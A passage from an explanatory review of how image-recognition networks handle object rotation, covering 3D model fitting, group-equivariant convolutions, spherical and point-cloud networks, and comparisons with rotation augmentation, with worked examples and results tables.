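Fitting a separate model for every category takes much longer as categories are added. At 0.41 seconds each, 1,000 NeMo models would take almost seven minutes per image. NOVUM's matching also grows in proportion to the number of categories but needs much less computation for each one. For 12 categories, it adds about 13.5 billion operations to the 84.5 billion that ResNet50 needs. For 1,000 categories, it would add about 1.1 trillion, which is a lot of computation but feasible.

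Nobody appears to have published results for such models on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The largest test seems to be in *ImageNet3D* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which used 189 categories of rigid objects and counted an answer as correct only if the category was right and the pose was within 30 degrees of the true pose. NOVUM scored 56.2 per cent, and a version of the mesh model with the same sphere for every category scored 57.4. Swin scored 53.2 and ResNet50 50.9, so the three-dimensional models led by only 3 to 7 points.

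On PASCAL3D+, which has 12 categories, NOVUM got both right for 89.8 per cent of objects. The photographs also differ between the datasets, but Ma and colleagues too conclude that performance drops clearly as the number of categories grows.

In a separate test, they trained pose estimators on 63 categories and tested them on others. The sphere model estimated the pose to within 30 degrees for 29.5 per cent of the new objects, compared with 37.1 per cent for ResNet50. An ordinary network trained on the new categories reached 53.6 per cent.

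## Architectures with rotation symmetry built in

Fitting a 3D model to a picture handles rotation by searching over poses. For in-plane rotation, engineers can avoid this search by designing a network's layers to respond predictably when the picture turns, so the network doesn't need to learn this from rotated examples. No design can guarantee the same predictable response to out-of-plane rotation if the network sees only one photograph.

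### One filter at four quarter turns

At each position in a picture, a convolutional layer multiplies a filter's weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. Shifting the picture shifts the resulting feature map by the same amount, but rotating the picture does not generally just rotate the feature map. A filter that responds to a vertical edge may not respond to the same edge once it is horizontal.

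In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) applied every filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, with the same weights. Suppose a filter adds up the left column of a 2 × 2 pixel patch. Its turned copies add up the top row, the right column and the bottom row. For a patch with 3 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row, the four sums are 5, 4, 1 and 2, in that order.

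| | Left column | Top row | Right column | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Patch turned 90° clockwise | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Turning the patch moves each number one place to the right, and the last number moves to the front. The largest number is 5 both times, so a layer that keeps only the largest is invariant to quarter turns. Applied to a whole picture, each copy of the filter produces a feature map. When the picture turns, each map turns with it and moves to the next place in the cycle.

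The same argument works for any filter. Let f(y) be the picture's value at pixel y and ψ the filter. With the filter turned by r and moved to position t, the layer's output is

F(r, t) = Σ f(y) ψ(r⁻¹(y − t))

where the sum covers all pixels y. A quarter turn q of the picture replaces f(y) with f(q⁻¹y). Writing y = qz turns the sum into

Σ f(z) ψ((q⁻¹r)⁻¹(z − q⁻¹t)) = F(q⁻¹r, q⁻¹t)

These are the original outputs at a different orientation and position.

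Later layers receive four maps from each filter, one for each orientation, so their filters have a set of weights for each map. When one of these filters makes a quarter turn, each set of weights rotates and moves to the map for the next orientation. This lets the filter detect a combination of parts, such as a mug's handle beside its body, at any quarter turn. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), a linear layer is equivariant if and only if it is a group convolution.

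Pooling over the four orientations gives invariance but discards the orientation of each part relative to the others. Cohen and Welling tested this on randomly rotated MNIST digits. An ordinary network misclassified 5.03 per cent of them, a network that pooled after every layer 3.21 per cent, and one that pooled only at the end 2.28 per cent. They halved the number of filters in the network that pooled only at the end, so that it had about as many weights as the ordinary one. By a rough calculation, it still needs about four times as many multiplications in most layers, because each filter produces four maps.

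The method also helped on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of mostly upright objects. Quarter-turn layers reduced one network's error from 9.44 to 8.84 per cent, and from 8.86 to 7.67 per cent when training included mirrored and shifted copies. The layers probably helped because edges and corners occur at many orientations even in upright objects. These tests don't show how well such a network recognizes everyday objects in unusual poses.

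### What pixel grids and borders spoil

The guarantee holds for every picture and any weights, even before training. It therefore covers categories that the network has seen only upright, whereas the kernel theory predicts that an ordinary network can't learn to handle rotation in these categories from seeing other categories rotated. The guarantee makes the network's answers consistent but not necessarily correct, so a network that calls an upright mug a bucket will call the turned mug a bucket too. It also applies only when the whole picture turns, so it doesn't cover an upside-down mug on an upright table.

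Rotating an image by 30 degrees moves its pixels off the grid, so a program has to estimate the new pixel values from their neighbours. The rotation also leaves empty corners, which show that the image has been rotated. In *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) removed this clue by blackening everything outside a central circle in both training and test images.

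Even quarter turns can break exact equivariance if a layer moves its window more than one pixel at a time, as most networks do to shrink their feature maps. Suppose a window two pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row of five. It covers pixels 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and never reaches pixel 5. After a half turn, it misses the pixel that used to be first. Edixhoven and colleagues show that exact equivariance requires i − k to be a multiple of s, where i is the width of the input, k is the width of the window and s is the step size, all in pixels.

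Changing a picture's width by one pixel can determine whether this condition holds. A small quarter-turn network was trained to tell a picture from its turned copy, which would be impossible if its symmetry were exact. It succeeded perfectly with a picture 32 pixels wide and failed with one 33 pixels wide, as the rule predicts for a network with a three-pixel window and two-pixel steps. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced layers that keep the symmetry exact while shrinking the feature maps, but these layers need extra computation.

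Networks also exploit the gap without being trained to. During training on ImageNet, the last stage of a quarter-turn network became less equivariant than it had been with random weights. Information about orientation probably helps with upright photographs, but equivariance also fell during training on images of tissue, which should have no preferred orientation. Edixhoven and colleagues found that networks with broken symmetry did worse than exactly equivariant ones on unfamiliar rotations but matched or beat them on common benchmarks. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) likewise found no correlation between rotation equivariance and accuracy on ImageNet, although networks with greater equivariance to shifts were more accurate.

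### When orientation changes the label

Full rotation invariance causes errors when rotating an image changes its correct label. *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (2021) tested this by rotating images of a handwritten 6. The correct label was "six" within 90 degrees of upright and "nine" at all other angles. A fully invariant network gives the same answer at every angle, so it is wrong for half of them.

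The paper's solution lets each layer learn the range of rotations over which it shares its weights. These partly equivariant networks solved the task and consistently beat fully equivariant ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The right range can also depend on the picture, because a 7 remains a 7 at any angle. *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* (2024) describes a network that learned a half-circle of rotations for the 6 and the full circle for the 7. On CIFAR-10, choosing a range for each picture worked about as well as using one range for all.

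### Why out-of-plane rotation does not act on images

Out-of-plane rotation reveals hidden surfaces, so no rule can calculate the new picture from the old one for every object. Two objects can look identical from one viewpoint but different after the same rotation, because their hidden surfaces differ.

Take two white cups without handles, A and B, that are identical except for a red dot on the back of B. Let c(x) be the picture of object x, and let R be a half turn about the vertical axis. Suppose a rule T could carry out this turn on pictures, so that for every object

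c(Rx) = T(c(x))

The cups look the same from the front, so c(A) = c(B). T therefore has the same input for both cups and must give the same output, so c(RA) = c(RB). But after the half turn the dot on B is visible and A is still plain, so c(RA) and c(RB) differ, which means no such rule T can exist.

The proof holds for any T, so a larger network or more training wouldn't help. No such pair exists for in-plane rotation if the lights turn with the object, because the turn reveals no new surface.

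The same cups show that useful image features can't be exactly equivariant to rotation in depth. Both cups have the same features from the front. If a half turn always changed features in the same known way, the cups would also have the same features from behind, and the network couldn't detect the dot even when it was visible.

Exact invariance is impossible for a similar reason. A mug with its handle hidden can look just like a handleless cup, so a classifier whose answer never changed as an object turned would have to give both the same name from every angle, even when the handle is visible. A classifier can still name most views of both correctly, but it has to learn this from examples or 3D models. Howell, Klee and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations*, conclude that engineers can build only the in-plane part of the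 symmetry into the step from picture to 3D representation.

Quarter-turn layers could help with in-plane rotations but offer no guarantee for out-of-plane ones. This limits what they could achieve on ObjectPose, where most networks did only slightly better on in-plane than on out-of-plane rotations.

### Networks that receive three-dimensional input

A complete 3D shape can be rotated computationally because the data already include its back. Spherical networks first convert the shape into values on a sphere, for example by casting rays and recording where they meet the surface. The layers then apply a filter at every rotation of the sphere, much as Cohen and Welling applied theirs at four quarter turns. Rotating the shape rotates the features by the same amount, apart from small errors caused by limited resolution.

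Other networks receive a point cloud, a list of the 3D positions of points on an object's surface. Rotation-invariant ones, such as RIConv++, describe each point relative to axes calculated from its neighbours. These descriptions stay the same when the whole cloud turns. Vector Neurons, an equivariant design, instead uses features that are themselves arrows in 3D space. A weighted sum of arrows v₁, v₂, … turns with the object, since

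w₁Rv₁ + w₂Rv₂ + … = R(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …)

The length of an arrow doesn't change when it turns, so later layers can use lengths as invariant features.

A depth camera records only the near side of an object, so its point cloud, like a photograph, lacks the far side. A rotation-invariant network gives the same output however those points are rotated, but this guarantee doesn't cover rotating the object itself, because the camera then records different parts of its surface.

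### Learning a map from a picture to a sphere

Two methods are designed to get some of the benefit of a spherical network from a single picture. Esteves, Sud and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain 3D Equivariant Image Embeddings*, first trained a spherical network to classify 3D shapes. They then trained a second network to predict, from one rendered view of an object, the features that the spherical network had calculated from the whole shape. If the second network's predictions were perfect, they would rotate exactly with the object.

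A program finds the rotation between two pictures by turning one picture's spherical features until they best match the other's. The test used pictures of different objects from the same category, in any orientation. The table shows the median error in degrees for this method and for a network trained to predict the pose directly.

| Test | Spherical features | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered airplanes | 7.3 | 44.4 |
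| Rendered cars | 4.6 | 10.5 |
| Rendered chairs | 12.3 | 25.6 |
| Rendered sofas | 9.7 | 24.5 |
| Photographs of airplanes | 13.8 | 36.5 |
| Photographs of cars | 8.2 | 16.2 |

The airplane errors exclude mistaken half turns because some of the airplanes are nearly symmetric. The results show that features can rotate roughly as intended, but exact rotation is no longer guaranteed. The second network has to guess what the back of an object looks like from similar objects, and it can't be right about both the plain cup and the dotted one.

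*Image to Sphere* (Klee, Biza and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler first step. Its model, Image2Sphere, lays an ordinary network's feature map over the half of a sphere that faces the camera and leaves the other half empty. Spherical layers then calculate a probability for each possible orientation, which lets the model represent uncertainty. For a cylinder marked with a dot, it predicts one orientation when the dot is visible and spreads the probability over many when the dot is hidden.

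Image2Sphere's advantage was largest when training data was scarce. On rendered objects from ten categories, with 100 training views of each object, its predicted orientation was within 15 degrees of the label for 72.8 per cent of the pictures, compared with 71.9 per cent for the next best method. With 20 views of each object, the scores were 62.3 and 51.5 per cent. Replacing the spherical step with ordinary layers that calculated the same kind of output lowered the score to 36.0 per cent. On PASCAL3D+ photographs, its median error of 9.8 degrees was barely better than the earlier best of 10.1, and results varied by 0.4 degrees between training runs.

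In Image2Sphere, only the layers after the projection are exactly equivariant to 3D rotations. When a mug turns in depth, some of its image features disappear and new ones come into view, so the features don't simply slide around the sphere. The ordinary network that produces these features doesn't guarantee in-plane equivariance either. Howell and colleagues replaced the fixed projection with a learned one and report better pose estimates on PASCAL3D+. *3D Equivariant Pose Regression via Direct Wigner-D Harmonics Prediction* (2024) keeps the fixed projection. All these tests measured how well the networks estimate an object's orientation, not whether they can name the object.

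### Built-in symmetry or rotated training data

The simpler alternative is to train an ordinary network on rotated copies of its examples, a form of augmentation. Most recent comparisons of the two methods use 3D data, where both can cover every rotation.

*Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2027) compared ten networks on point clouds: five ordinary, three rotation-invariant and two using Vector Neurons. Turning an object hardly changed the features of the rotation-invariant and Vector Neuron networks, but noise in the points' positions often changed them a lot. On four of the five data sets, the rotation-invariant networks were among the most sensitive to noise. This may be partly because a small shift in a few neighbouring points can tilt the local axes.

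The researchers then retrained all ten networks to produce similar features for an object and its rotated, noisy and partly hidden copies. On a separate test with 15 kinds of damage to the point clouds, the best rotation-invariant network, RIConv++, and the best ordinary one, PointMLP, both averaged 82.3 per cent. The best ordinary network varied between training runs, but RIConv++ stayed level with it.

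To test rotation itself, they retrained the ordinary networks on a wider range of rotated copies and turned 300 test objects in 10-degree steps about four kinds of axis. The table shows how far each network's average accuracy was below that of RIConv++.

| Network | Source of its rotation tolerance | Percentage points below RIConv++ |
|---|---|---|
| PointMLP | Augmentation | 3.7 |
| VN-PointNet | Vector Neurons | 5.4 |
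| DGCNN | Augmentation | 7.6 |
| PointTransformer | Augmentation | 8.0 |
| VN-DGCNN | Vector Neurons | 8.4 |
| PointNet | Augmentation | 9.1 |
| PointNet++ | Augmentation | 10.4 |

The augmented networks did about as well at large angles as at small ones, so augmentation had largely removed the effect of rotation. But widening the range of training rotations lowered accuracy even on upright objects, with DGCNN falling from 95.0 to 84.7 per cent on undamaged ones. PointMLP still did better than both Vector Neurons networks, so exact symmetry doesn't ensure the highest accuracy. The test covered only ten categories and left out shapes such as bottles, which look the same as they turn about their vertical axis.

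Built-in symmetry should help most when examples are few, because the network doesn't have to learn the effect of rotation. Image2Sphere's results fit this, but in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025), a study of molecules, the augmented network sometimes did better than the equivariant one with little data. The equivariant network's error also fell faster as the training set grew. With large training sets, some researchers now prefer augmentation because it is simpler and needs less computation. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* gives the example of AlphaFold3, a model that predicts molecular structures, which dropped the equivariant design of AlphaFold2.

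Augmentation can match the average accuracy of an equivariant network, but it doesn't guarantee exact symmetry. In *Certified World Models* (2026), a network predicted how a simple scene would change over ten steps. Without augmentation, its error was 1.8 to 2.8 times as large at unfamiliar angles as at familiar ones. With augmentation, the errors were about equal. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) also found that training on every rotation closed the gap in task performance but didn't make the symmetry exact.

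Part of the advantage of built-in symmetry can come from extra computation at test time. The equivariant model in *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) in effect averages its output over several rotated copies of each input. An ordinary model trained on rotated copies but tested on one copy of each input never reached the target accuracy with three or more rotations. It matched the equivariant model when it also averaged over rotated copies at test time. Averaging an ordinary photograph classifier's scores over all four quarter turns of a square picture also makes it exactly invariant to those turns, at four times the computation.
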